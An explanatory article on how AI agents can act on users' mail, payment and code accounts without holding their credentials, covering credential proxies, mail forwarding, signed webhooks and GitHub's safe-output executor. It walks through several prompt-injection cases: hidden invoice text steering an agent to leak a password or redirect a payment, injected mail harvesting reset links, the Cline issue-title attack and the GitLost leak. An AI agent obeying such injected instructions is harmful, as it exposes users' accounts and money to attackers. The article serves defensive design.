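# How AI agents can act on a user's accounts without holding the user's credentials

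## Accounts, credentials and what it means not to hold them

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. People use agents to sort mail, file documents, change code and pay bills, mostly in accounts that other companies run, so the agent needs access to those accounts. The simplest way to provide it is to give the agent whatever the user has, such as a password, a logged-in browser or a key copied from a settings page. Engineers have also built ways for the agent to do the work while the password or key stays elsewhere, and these differ a good deal in what they protect.

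Every such design has a *user*, whose account it is, and an *account provider*, the outside service that runs the account, such as a mail host, a code host or a bank. A *credential* is anything the provider accepts as proof of a right to act. Examples include passwords, the session cookie a browser keeps after a login, the API key a program sends with its requests, and the private key a program uses to sign them. Many credentials work for anyone who presents them, so a provider that receives a valid API key will usually carry out the request whether it comes from the user's laptop or a stranger's.

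The remaining part is the *agent runtime*, which is everything the model's output can steer. It includes the model loop, its tools, its memory and the sandbox where its code runs. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol for users to approve single operations, argues that any text entering the model's context can shape its output, so neither the output nor any component acting on it should be trusted. A key in an environment variable of the sandbox is inside the runtime even if nobody pasted it into a prompt, because the model can write a command that prints it.

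In this invented example, a freelancer named Mara has 40,000 messages stored with her mail host and receives 60 a day, four of which are invoices from three suppliers. She wants an agent to record the invoices, query one that is wrong and pay one of 240 euros. The agent needs to read four messages, send one reply and make one payment. Her mail password would let it open all 40,000 messages, write to anyone under her name and use the password-reset links that other services send her. Her bank login would likewise give it access to well over 240 euros.

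### From one injected message to a lost account

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. Security people call this variant indirect prompt injection because the candidate does it without access to the system.

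In SQL injection, an older attack similar to prompt injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and filtering can make prompt injection harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent it the way programmers prevent SQL injection.

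Suppose an attacker takes over one supplier's mailbox and sends Mara an invoice with an extra line in white type. The harm depends on what the runtime contains when the model reads that line. If it contains only copies of the day's invoices, the attacker can get a wrong amount into her records. If it contains her mail password, the line has to work only once. The agent sends the password to the attacker's server, and the attacker can then log in from his own machine. Deleting the message, shutting the agent down or switching to a model that resists the trick won't help Mara, because the password works until she changes it, and she first has to notice the theft. Yu and colleagues call this way of building agents "authorization by exposure". The builder lets the agent act by putting a reusable secret into the runtime, so an attacker who controls the agent for a few seconds can keep access to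 the account long afterward.

An incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, shows how long a token can stay usable after the agent that put it at risk is removed. In December 2025 Cline set up a workflow in which the model Claude read every new issue that anyone filed on its public code repository, with permission to run shell commands. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that an attacker could write instructions into an issue's title, get the model to run code, and plant files in a cache that the nightly release job also used. The release job had the tokens for publishing Cline's software. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January and made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within half an hour and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On 17 February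 somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorized version, which was the current release for about eight hours but only installed an unrelated, harmless program. The token was in the release job rather than the agent's runtime, though the agent could be used to tamper with that job through the shared cache. Removing the agent did not revoke the token, which still worked eight days later.

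### The confused deputy

Keeping the credential out of the runtime prevents this kind of theft, but it leaves an older problem, which Hardy (1988) named in *The Confused Deputy*. He tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a system directory that also held a file of usage statistics and the company's billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to files in that directory so that it could update the statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

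A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to misuse authority it legitimately has. In the case Hardy described, the user never had the right to write to the billing file, and no secret leaked. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from both the user who started it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write.

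Hardy found problems with the obvious patches. If the compiler refused every file in the system directory, it would refuse some legitimate requests, and a check for the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files open. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

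Mara's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with her authority on text that her suppliers wrote, and the bank can't tell whether she or a supplier prompted a transfer request. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's colleagues could rewrite the compiler to state which authority it was using, but a model reads everything as one stream of text. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the agent can. He also repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would be safe, but an agent that had read a supplier's invoice couldn't pay anyone, so Mara's bill would go unpaid. If the agent is to pay it, something outside the model has to establish that Mara wants this payment made.

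### Three different claims

The statement that an agent does not hold the user's credentials can mean any of the following:

1. The agent cannot read the secret.
2. The agent has no reusable authority.
3. The agent cannot cause an operation the user did not authorize.

Yu and colleagues give definitions that help distinguish these. Material is *authority-bearing* at a provider if possessing it, or something derived from it that the provider accepts, enables operations there under the authority of the person who enrolled it. *Reusable authority* is the capability to cause more than one operation through such material or any derived artefact the provider accepts. The clauses about derived material matter most in practice. For example, a mail host issues a session cookie in exchange for the password, and the cookie opens the same mailbox. An agent that receives the cookie instead of the password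 can do nearly as much damage while the cookie lasts.

A system can use a credential without holding it. SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, allows this. *RFC 9987* specifies a program that keeps a user's private keys and performs operations with them on request (the program is called an "agent", but has nothing to do with AI). The user can forward access to it across a connection, so that a remote machine can use the keys without receiving them. An intruder on that machine cannot copy a key, but can request a signature, use it to log in to a third machine, and run any number of commands there. The intruder can keep requesting signatures for as long as the forwarding lasts.

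The first claim can also hold while the third fails. Suppose Mara's agent reaches her bank through a credential proxy, a component outside the runtime that adds the real key to each outgoing request, so the runtime contains nothing that the bank would accept. The agent follows the white line in the invoice and writes a request to send the 240 euros to a different account number. The proxy adds the key, and the bank pays. In Yu and colleagues' ratings, Aegis, an open-source proxy of this kind, keeps the secret from a compromised agent but does not tie its use to an operation the user approved. They based the ratings on public documentation and made them to contrast other systems with their own protocol, so readers may discount the comparison as a whole, but can still check the logic on this point for themselves.

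Whether the second claim holds behind such a proxy depends on how strictly one reads the definition, since the agent can still send repeated requests. Yu and colleagues nonetheless count credential proxies among the designs that keep reusable authority away from the agent, presumably because nothing in the runtime would give access to the bank without the proxy. That reading seems more useful, because Mara can end the abuse by switching off the proxy, which would not stop a thief who had the key itself.

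The third claim depends on what the user has authorized. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses two helpful terms for this. A *grant* delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an *approval* is an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. Material the agent finds while working can inform a decision, but it is neither a grant nor an approval. For example, an invoice may contain an amount and an account number, but it cannot give the agent permission to pay.

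The third claim can therefore hold where the second fails. If Mara knowingly gives her agent a token that can only read invoices from her three suppliers, the agent has reusable authority, but any reading it does with the token is within what she agreed to. Yu and colleagues make much the same distinction between two ways an attacker can win. In extraction, the attacker obtains authority-bearing material, and in misuse, the provider executes an operation that the user did not authorize. A design can prevent either one without preventing the other.

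### How common exposure is

The best measurement so far concerns skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. Keyword and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in a sandbox stocked with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the material the skill processed. They then manually reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

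Debugging output was the main cause of credential exposure. A developer prints a token to the screen while testing and forgets to remove the line. On an ordinary computer this would be a small lapse, but agent software feeds printed output back into the model's context, where an attacker can use an injected instruction to retrieve the token. Chen and colleagues found this problem in 352 skills, including one for Google Workspace that printed both the short-lived token and the longer-lived one used to renew it. The source code of 107 skills, some of them among the 352, contained credentials. Secrets that developers deleted after the researchers alerted them remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

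Of the 520 skills, 237 leaked credentials under injection but not in ordinary use. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 466 skills leaked "during normal execution", and it is safer to read that number as skills that leaked at run time under either condition. The 3.1% is a share of published skills, whether or not anyone installs them, and the researchers counted a leak only where a credential went somewhere that the skill's stated purpose did not require. They classed 907 of the suspicious skills as benign because the skills used credentials as declared. Many of those presumably still put a working key into the runtime, which is exposure as Yu and colleagues use the term. The 3.1% is therefore best read as a measure of mishandling, and it is little guide to how many agents hold credentials.

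Most of the figures on that second question come from vendors. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* draws on the systems of the company's customers, who buy its software for controlling what agents can access, and reports percentages without the counts behind them. It found that 51% of the external actions available to "agentic chatbots", the company's term for chat assistants that employees have connected to company systems, used a hard-coded credential instead of OAuth, the standard by which a provider issues a limited token to an application. In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, attributed this to convenience and to most of the business users who build such chatbots knowing about passwords and API keys but not understanding OAuth. The model cannot necessarily read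 a key stored in a chatbot platform's settings, so 51% is not the rate at which the first claim fails, but it does suggest that long-lived keys are still the default.

Token Security also reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used, though their access remained active. A chatbot that never runs isn't exposed to prompt injection, but its key is still valid. 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to the whole organization, so any employee could start one and act with whatever access its creator had attached.

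## Sending data to the agent instead of granting access

Recording invoices is the easiest of Mara's three tasks to arrange without a credential, because she can have the day's four invoices sent to the agent. This uses a *push channel*, a route by which the user or the account provider sends chosen data to the agent, which cannot request more. Mara decides which messages leave her mailbox, so she doesn't have to give the agent access to it and trust the agent to open the right ones.

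In the simplest case, she sends the data herself. She saves an invoice as a PDF or exports a year of bank transactions, then uploads the file to a conversation with the agent. This doesn't leave the agent connected to her accounts. But the bank decides what goes into the export, so it can contain much more than the task requires, and it is out of date as soon as the next payment goes through. Sharing invoices by hand four times a day also leaves her with much of the work she wanted to hand off.

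### Forwarding mail to the agent's address

Suppose Mara's mail host is Gmail. Nylas, a company that sells developers a common interface to mail and calendar accounts, also hosts mailboxes for agents, and Nylas' *How to ingest Gmail with email forwarding* explains how to fill one from a user's Gmail account:

1. The developer of Mara's agent creates an address for it on a domain the developer has registered. An application with many customers should have one address for each, so that their mail stays apart.
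2. Mara enters the address in Gmail's forwarding settings. Gmail sends a confirmation message to the new address, with a numeric code and a link, and forwards nothing until somebody confirms.
3. Mara chooses which messages to forward.
4. When a message reaches the agent's mailbox, Nylas notifies the developer's server within one or two seconds, and the server passes the message to the agent.

The confirmation in step 2 is meant to stop people from forwarding mail to an address whose owner hasn't agreed to it. Google skips it for some addresses, such as those on the sender's own domain. Here the confirmation message goes to a mailbox that no human reads, so Nylas supplies a short script that finds the confirmation link and opens it. The script can run once during set-up and doesn't need the model. If a developer leaves it running, it should check which Gmail account the request came from,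 because a stranger could enter the agent's address in his own settings and the script as printed would confirm that too.

Mara has three options for step 3. The first is blanket forwarding, which sends a copy of every new message except spam, according to Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account*, so the agent would get nearly all of her 60 messages a day. The second is to create a filter for each supplier's billing address, by typing a search such as `from:billing@supplier.example` and ticking the option to forward matching messages. The agent then gets the four invoices. Google tells users to turn off blanket forwarding first, because otherwise the rest of the mail is forwarded too. The third is to forward single messages by hand, or to copy the agent in on outgoing ones, which gives Mara the most control but only works when she remembers.

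Forwarding applies only to messages that arrive after she turns it on, so the agent doesn't receive the 40,000 already in her mailbox. This provides most of the security benefit, but it also limits what the agent can do. It can't compare a new invoice with last year's unless she sends last year's as well. Forwarded messages lose their Gmail folders and labels, and any reply goes out from the agent's own address. Gmail doesn't forward spam, so if it wrongly files an invoice as spam, the agent never sees the invoice and can't search for it. She may not find out until the supplier sends a reminder.

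Someone also has to switch forwarding on. Google's *Method*, a reference page for a call named `updateAutoForwarding`, documents a way to do this through an API, but only for service accounts to which an organization has delegated authority over its whole domain. Nylas therefore slightly overstates the limit when it tells developers that no such API exists. A company could set up forwarding for its staff in bulk, while an app that Mara installs herself has to walk her through the settings page. According to Google's *Let users automatically forward their own Gmail emails*, automatic forwarding is allowed by default, but administrators of its business accounts can restrict it to internal addresses or turn it off, which also stops existing rules and filters from forwarding.

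### Webhooks

The notification in step 4 is a webhook, an HTTP request that a service sends to a web address the developer has registered whenever a chosen type of event occurs. Payment companies, code hosts and many other account providers offer webhooks, so an agent can receive far more than mail this way. The documentation for Stripe, a payment processor, explains in detail how webhooks work.

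The developer registers an address, picks the types of event to receive, such as successful payments, and gets a signing secret. Nylas first tests the address by sending it a random value, which the server must send back within ten seconds. After that, each event arrives as structured text in the body of a request.

Anyone who finds the address can send requests to it too. Nylas' *Verify webhook signatures* warns that a forged notice of a new message could set off replies or other jobs. The remedy is an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a secret that sender and receiver share. Without the secret nobody can produce the right code, and changing one byte of the message changes it. Stripe computes its code over the time of sending, a full stop and the body of the request:

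signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, timestamp + "." + body)

The developer's server repeats the calculation and compares the results. In Python the check takes a few lines:

```python
import hashlib, hmac, time

def is_genuine(secret, timestamp, body, signature):
    signed = timestamp.encode() + b"." + body
    expected = hmac.new(secret, signed, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
    recent = abs(time.time() - int(timestamp)) <= 300
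    return recent and hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature)
```

Here `secret` and `body` are raw bytes. The check has to run on the body exactly as it arrived, because many web frameworks parse the text and write it out again with different spacing, which makes genuine events fail. `compare_digest` takes the same time wherever the two codes differ. An ordinary comparison stops at the first difference, so an attacker who times many attempts could work out the right code piece by piece.

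The line with `300` guards against replays, in which an attacker captures a genuine request and sends it again later. The server rejects any request more than 300 seconds old, and the attacker can't change the timestamp because the signature covers it. Stripe's own libraries also default to five minutes. But Nylas signs only the body, and so does the code host GitHub, according to GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*. A captured request from either keeps a valid signature until the developer changes the secret, so the server needs another way to recognize events it has already handled. The automation company Zapier follows a shared specification called Standard Webhooks, and its signature covers a delivery identifier as well as the timestamp and body, according to Zapier's *Verify signatures*.

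After checking an event, the server acknowledges it with a success code. Stripe advises developers to do this before any slow work, which is especially important with agents because a model may spend minutes on an invoice. Nylas resends an event if it gets no answer within 20 seconds, so if the server runs the agent first and the agent takes longer than that, it will receive the same invoice twice. It is safer for the server to put the event in a queue, acknowledge it, and let the agent work from the queue.

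If Stripe gets no acknowledgement, it resends the event for up to three days. Nylas makes five attempts, the last 10 to 20 minutes after the first, and then drops the event, so a half-hour outage on the developer's side can lose some events. This does little lasting harm with forwarded mail, because the message stays in the agent's mailbox and the server can check there at intervals. Duplicates happen even when everything works, so developers usually record each event's identifier and skip any event they have already received. Without this check, Mara could find the same invoice twice in her records or, if the agent were able to pay, lose 240 euros to a second payment. Stripe also doesn't guarantee that events arrive in order, so the notice that an invoice was paid can arrive before the notice that it was created.

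Unlike the credentials in the previous section, a webhook secret does not give access to the Stripe account. Someone who steals it can only forge events, but that is still a reason to keep the secret and the signature check on the developer's server, outside the agent runtime. A manipulated agent that could read the secret could send itself a false notice that a customer had paid.

### Events that only announce a change

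Gmail also offers push notifications, but an agent still needs access to the mailbox to use them. Google's *Push Notifications* explains that an app first calls the Gmail API to start a watch on the user's mailbox. When the mailbox changes, the app receives a notification containing only the email address and a history number that marks the mailbox's new state. To find out what changed, the app has to call the API again with a token for Mara's mailbox. The app can limit notifications to certain labels, such as the inbox, but it still needs the token. It also has to renew the watch at least every seven days, and it should check the mailbox periodically because Google may delay or drop notifications in extreme situations.

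Stripe can send either kind of event. A *snapshot* event contains the affected object, such as a payment, as it was when the event occurred. A *thin* event identifies the object, and the developer's server fetches the current version with an API key. Stripe recommends thin events for new integrations. A snapshot that arrives after two days of retries may be badly out of date, and it also reveals more to anyone who reads the server's logs. But the server needs no key to read a snapshot, which is an advantage for a developer who wants to keep keys away from an agent.

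The developer can also use thin events and keep the key on the server, which fetches the payment and passes only the result to the agent. The agent still has a push channel, as long as it can't choose what the server fetches. If it can send the server an identifier it chooses, it has delegated access through the server.

Nylas falls between the two kinds. Its general documentation describes notifications that contain the changed object, up to 1 MB, and lets developers choose which message fields to include. Above that limit, Nylas removes the body and the server has to fetch the message. Its guide to Gmail forwarding describes notifications that contain only summary fields and require a second call for the full text, so a developer should test which applies. In either case the server may need an API key. That key opens the agent's mailbox, which holds only what Mara forwarded, but in Nylas's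 examples the same key creates mailboxes and reads from them, using an identifier in the request to select the mailbox. In an application with many customers, it would presumably open the forwarded mail of all of them, so putting it in the agent runtime would undo the separation between customers that step 1 set up.

### Credentials inside the data

Pushed mail often gives the agent authority, even though the agent gets only copies and no key. Mara's mail includes password-reset links and one-time codes from other services, which work as well from a copy as from the original message.

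Suppose Mara forwards all her email to the agent. An attacker who knows her address requests a password reset from her accounting service. The service emails her a reset link, and Gmail forwards a copy to the agent. The attacker has also sent her an email with a hidden instruction for the agent to find reset messages and send their contents to his server. If the agent follows the instruction and can send data out, he uses the link to set a new password and takes over the account. The short life of reset links and codes gives little protection, because the copy arrives within seconds.

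By Yu and colleagues' definitions, the link is authority-bearing at the accounting service, and the new password it leads to is reusable authority there. The agent now holds a credential for a different account, though it never held one for Mara's mailbox. Gmail's forwarding confirmation is a smaller example of the same problem. According to Nylas, a plain web request to the confirmation link activates forwarding, so anyone who can read the message can approve the change.

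The filter on Mara's three suppliers excludes most of these messages. Her bank, her accounting service and Google write from other addresses, so their codes and links stay in her own mailbox. But a supplier with a customer portal might send sign-in links from its billing address, and an emailed invoice can include a link that opens a payment page without a login. Mara should filter on each supplier's full billing address, because a filter on the whole domain would also include mail from the portal or the support desk. She could also require the word "invoice" in the subject, but might then miss a bill with a different subject. The developer's server can also pass on only the attached PDF, since the agent doesn't need the links in the message to record an amount.

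Filters work less well on an export or a shared folder, where the user may not know what is inside. A chat history can include a password that a colleague pasted in years ago, and a folder of project files can include a key. Mara would have to search the files before sharing them, which few people do.

### Forged senders and injected text

A filter that selects messages by sender relies on the From line, which the sender writes and can falsify. Gmail checks incoming mail for forgeries and doesn't forward messages it puts in the spam folder. This keeps some fake invoices from reaching the agent, but it can also block a genuine invoice that Gmail mistakes for spam.

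Gmail doesn't protect the agent's own address in this way, because anyone who learns it can write to it directly. Nylas suggests a list of permitted senders on the agent's mailbox, which stops strangers who write under their own names but not necessarily a stranger who writes under a supplier's name. Forwarding makes that impostor harder to detect. Gmail's automatic forwarding keeps the supplier in the From line, but Google's servers deliver the copy, so a check that the mail came from the supplier's own servers will fail even for genuine invoices. Google's *Best practices for forwarding email to Gmail* warns of a similar problem with mail forwarded to Gmail, which Gmail may wrongly mark as spam or phishing. The developer's server can also check the cryptographic signature that many mail hosts attach for the sender's domain, which usually survives forwarding if nobody alters the message.

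When Mara forwards a message by hand, the From line contains her address, and the supplier's name appears only in the text below. Software that reads the name from that text relies on something anyone could have typed. But unlike with a filter, Mara has at least looked at the message before sending it.

Signed webhooks don't prove who wrote a message either. A valid signature from Nylas shows that Nylas sent the event and nobody changed it in transit. If the invoice includes a line in white type, the signature covers that line along with the amount. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send mail from the supplier's real address, and that mail passes the filter, the list of permitted senders and the cryptographic check.

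Push channels therefore do little to prevent prompt injection, and an agent that uses them needs the same defences against injected text as any other. They do limit how much the attacker can reach. He can falsify Mara's records and, if the agent has some way to send data out, obtain the invoices it already has. He can't have it search her mailbox for contracts or bank letters, because neither the agent nor the server behind it has access to that mailbox. The agent's own mailbox does grow, though, and a thief could learn a good deal about a business from a year of invoices. Nylas deletes mail after 30 days on its free plan, and a developer on any plan could delete messages once the agent has recorded them.

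### Rules that stay on

A forwarding rule is a setting in Mara's account, so it stays active after she stops using the agent. If she cancels her subscription and forgets to delete the filters, Gmail keeps forwarding her invoices to the developer. If the developer goes out of business and lets its domain lapse, whoever buys the domain can create the same address and read the invoices sent there.

Gmail shows a notice that forwarding is on, but only for the first week. After that, nothing in ordinary use reminds Mara that copies of her mail are still being sent out. The watch behind Gmail's push notifications is safer in this respect because it expires within seven days unless the app renews it. Turning off blanket forwarding also doesn't stop filters that forward mail, so she has to change or delete each of those separately. The best time to do this is when she stops using the agent, and a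 yearly check of the filter list would catch any she missed.

Forwarding rules are useful to intruders because of the same persistence. Google advises anyone who sees the notice but didn't set up forwarding to change their password immediately and then, as a separate step, turn forwarding off. Turbot's *Control*, an automated check for the settings of Google business accounts, recommends disabling automatic forwarding because an attacker who gets into one employee's account could create rules that send company data out. An administrator looking at the settings can't easily tell such a rule from one that feeds an invoice agent. Following the recommendation blocks both, though employees can still forward invoices by hand.

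## Acting through the agent's own account, drafts and proposals

Suppose Mara ordered two software licences, but the supplier charged her for three on one of the four forwarded invoices. The agent can spot the error from its copy, but it can't reply through a push channel. It can still get a query to the supplier without access to Mara's mailbox, either by writing from its own account or by drafting a proposal that Mara, or a simple program with the necessary permission, carries out.

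### An account of its own

The agent can also write to the supplier from the mailbox that receives Mara's forwarded invoices. Nylas sells such mailboxes as Agent Accounts, which it introduced in beta in April 2026. Each comes with a calendar, from which the agent can send Mara an invitation for the day a payment is due. She receives it as she would a colleague's invitation, so the agent doesn't need permission to write to her calendar.

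File storage can work the same way. Mara creates a folder for invoices and shares it with the agent's address. The agent logs in to its own account, and the storage service lets it open that folder but none of her other files. If she later adds a contract to the folder, the agent can read that too. An agent that only reads invoices needs only viewing rights. With editing rights, a manipulated agent could also overwrite or delete the files.

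In all these cases, the provider treats the agent as a separate party with its own permissions and logs which actions were the agent's. The code host GitLab does this for agents that run on a schedule. According to DQ Channels' *GitLab agentic automations*, each automation has a dedicated service account (an account for a program) with limited permissions, and the audit log distinguishes its actions from people's. But when someone calls GitLab's agent from the chat program Slack, GitLab says the request runs with that person's permissions. This is delegated access, so a manipulated agent could do anything that person's permissions allow.

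An agent with its own mailbox can write to anyone, including an attacker. Nylas lets developers set rules for outgoing mail based on lists of addresses, so the developer of Mara's agent could permit only Mara and the three suppliers. That would stop the agent from sending invoices to a stranger. But an attacker who had taken over one supplier's mailbox would be writing from a permitted address, and could ask for the other two suppliers' invoices and receive them in a reply. To prevent that, the developer could run the agent separately for each supplier, with access to only that supplier's messages.

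### What the separate identity costs

The agent's account has a credential too. In Nylas's examples, each message is sent with an API key, which should be kept outside the agent runtime for the reasons given in the previous section. A developer can also set an app password so that an ordinary mail program can open the mailbox, but that is one more secret to protect. Anyone who stole either credential could read the forwarded invoices and write to suppliers as the agent, but could not use it to open Mara's mailbox. The theft could do more harm if the agent had used its address to sign up for other services, because those services would probably send password resets to the same inbox. Nylas publishes instructions for signing an agent up to other services and extracting one-time codes from its inbox.

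Someone also has to set up the agent's account, monitor it and eventually close it, as Nylas warns developers. For an assistant that helps one person with her own mail, Nylas recommends delegated access as simpler and safer, because she can withdraw it in her provider's settings. That seems right for an agent that has to search the mailbox. Delegated access would be a poor choice for Mara's query, because letting the agent read her mail would open the whole mailbox to it for the sake of one invoice.

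The supplier may be harder to satisfy, because the query concerns money and comes from an address it has never seen, as an invoice fraud might. A careful clerk may ignore it. Less careful clerks may get used to receiving messages on Mara's behalf from unfamiliar addresses, which would help the next impostor. Mara can reduce the problem by introducing the agent in an email from her own address, with the agent copied in.

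The conversation can also split. The agent can mark its message as a reply to the supplier's, so the supplier's mail program may group the two messages. But Mara's mailbox won't contain the reply unless the agent copies her in, and the supplier's answer goes to the agent. If Mara then writes to the supplier herself, there will be two threads about the same invoice.

Finally, the supplier may take the agent's words as Mara's. If the agent writes that she will pay for the third licence after all, the supplier could reasonably believe it. Whether she owes the money depends on the law and on what she led the supplier to expect. A footer saying that an automated assistant wrote the message and cannot agree to changes would help. The developer's software should add this footer, since a manipulated model could leave it out.

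### Drafts, and what Gmail allows

Most of these problems disappear if the agent writes the query and Mara sends it. In the simplest version, the agent shows her the text and she pastes it into a reply. The message comes from her address, stays in the thread, and goes out only after she has had a chance to read it. The agent could also give her a `mailto:` link that opens her mail program with the address, subject and text filled in, but this usually starts a new message instead of a reply. Neither method needs permission from her mail host.

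It would be more convenient for Mara to find the draft in her Drafts folder, but some program would then need access to her account, and Gmail has no permission that allows drafting without sending. In its list of Gmail scopes, the named permissions an app can request, Google describes `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails". The equivalent scope for Gmail add-ons also covers both, as do the broader scopes that let an app read and compose mail. `gmail.insert` lets an app add emails to the mailbox, but Google doesn't describe it as a way to create drafts.

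Nylas advises that a drafting agent write drafts and not send directly, but Gmail's token allows both, so this is only a convention there. Nylas lists `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` as separate Microsoft permissions, and an app with only the first can save a draft but not send it. `Mail.ReadWrite` isn't narrow either, because it also lets the app read and delete Mara's mail.

On Gmail, the limit has to come from a program that holds the token and offers the agent a single operation, such as saving a draft. It may be better to keep the draft out of Gmail altogether. The program can store the text in its own queue, show it to Mara, and send it once she approves. It then needs only `gmail.send`, which covers sending but not reading. (Making sure that the message sent is exactly the one she approved is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

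### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub has published a detailed design for this kind of queue as part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Developers describe a task in ordinary language, and the software compiles it into a workflow for GitHub Actions, the service that runs jobs when something happens in a code repository. A typical task, much like the one Cline gave its agent, is to read new issues (bug reports and requests) and sort or answer them.

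Suppose the agent should open an issue about a bug it has found. The work goes through several jobs:

1. The agent job reads the repository. It has read permissions only, and a firewall limits which sites it can reach. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, the keys for the language model and for the agent's tools are in separate containers that the agent cannot open.
2. The agent calls a tool named `create_issue` with a title and a text. A small server checks that the request has the right fields and appends it to a file as a line of JSON. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet. The agent gets an identifier back, which only confirms that the server recorded the request, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.
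3. When the agent has finished, a detection job examines the file. It asks a language model to look for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code.
4. A further job, which the agent never runs in, validates the request and creates the issue. It has permission to write issues. For a pull request, which is a proposed code change, GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists write permission for the repository's contents and its pull requests instead.

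The recorded request might look like this:

```json
{"type": "create_issue",
 "title": "Memory leak in data processor",
 "body": "Memory use grows until the process stops.",
 "labels": ["bug"]}
```

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets the order of validation. The software checks the fields again, then counts the requests of each type and rejects the whole batch if any count exceeds the workflow author's limit. It cleans the text, removes links to sites not on the author's list, and checks that the target repository is permitted. It then replaces placeholders with real issue numbers before calling GitHub's API. If a request fails any check, the software does not make the API call for that request.

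The specification bans write credentials from the agent job but allows a read-only token there, although GitHub's website advertises "0 secrets" for the agent. The token cannot change anything, but if it can read private code, an attacker who steals it could read that code too.

The detection job is the weakest of these protections. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, so text that fooled the agent may also get past the detection job. Workflow authors can also turn it off. If it crashes, however, the workflow stops without writing anything. The ordinary checks in the writing job, such as a limit of one issue, are more dependable because persuasive text can't change how they work.

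An agent's proposal can take effect without a person reviewing it. GitHub has a staged mode that shows what would happen without doing it, but otherwise the writing job can publish comments, and in an experimental feature even merge code, without human review. A pull request normally gives maintainers another chance to review the change, because it takes effect only when someone merges it. The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* reports GitHub's figure that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

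### A short list of operations

The executor, which carries out the agent's proposals, should accept only a few fixed operations. If GitHub's writing job ran any command it found in the file, an attacker would only need to get the agent to write a command there. The executor would then be a confused deputy, using its full write access on the attacker's behalf even though the agent held no credential.

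In GitHub's connection to Jira, another company's tracker for tasks and bugs, the executor holds a Jira API token. The agent can ask the executor to create an issue, change an issue's summary or description, add a comment or add a label, each once per run by default. The agent cannot request any other Jira call, even one the token would allow.

The executor also has to treat every field within a permitted operation as untrusted. Checking the format is not enough, because an attacker's address can have the same format as a supplier's. It is often safest not to let the agent fill in the field at all. In GitHub's design, the author configures which issue receives a comment, and the agent can choose the issue only if the author has explicitly allowed any target. If the agent does supply a value, the executor checks it against a list. For example, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*,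 an agent can pick the branch for a code change only if the name matches a pattern the author set.

Files that the agent leaves behind are untrusted input too. GitHub's specification describes an attack that could occur when the executor searches the agent's workspace for a copy of a repository. A manipulated agent could plant a folder whose settings falsely name that repository, so that the executor picks the wrong folder. The settings of git, the version-control program, can also specify other programs for git to run, and those would run in a process that has the write token. GitHub's software therefore checks a list of copies that the compiler wrote before the agent started. If it still has to search, it uses a git command that only reads the setting. An invoice program that attaches whatever file the agent names would have a similar weakness, because the agent could name the file where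 the program keeps its key.

These protections apply only to GitHub's own operations. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. Developers who write their own executor have to write the checks too.

### A leak through a permitted comment

Even a well-built executor can publish something it shouldn't. *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (InfoQ, July 2026) describes GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma found. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read the issue and posted a comment in response. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers hid instructions in a public issue, and the agent copied private material into its public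 comment. The agent stole no token and used only an operation that the workflow's author had allowed.

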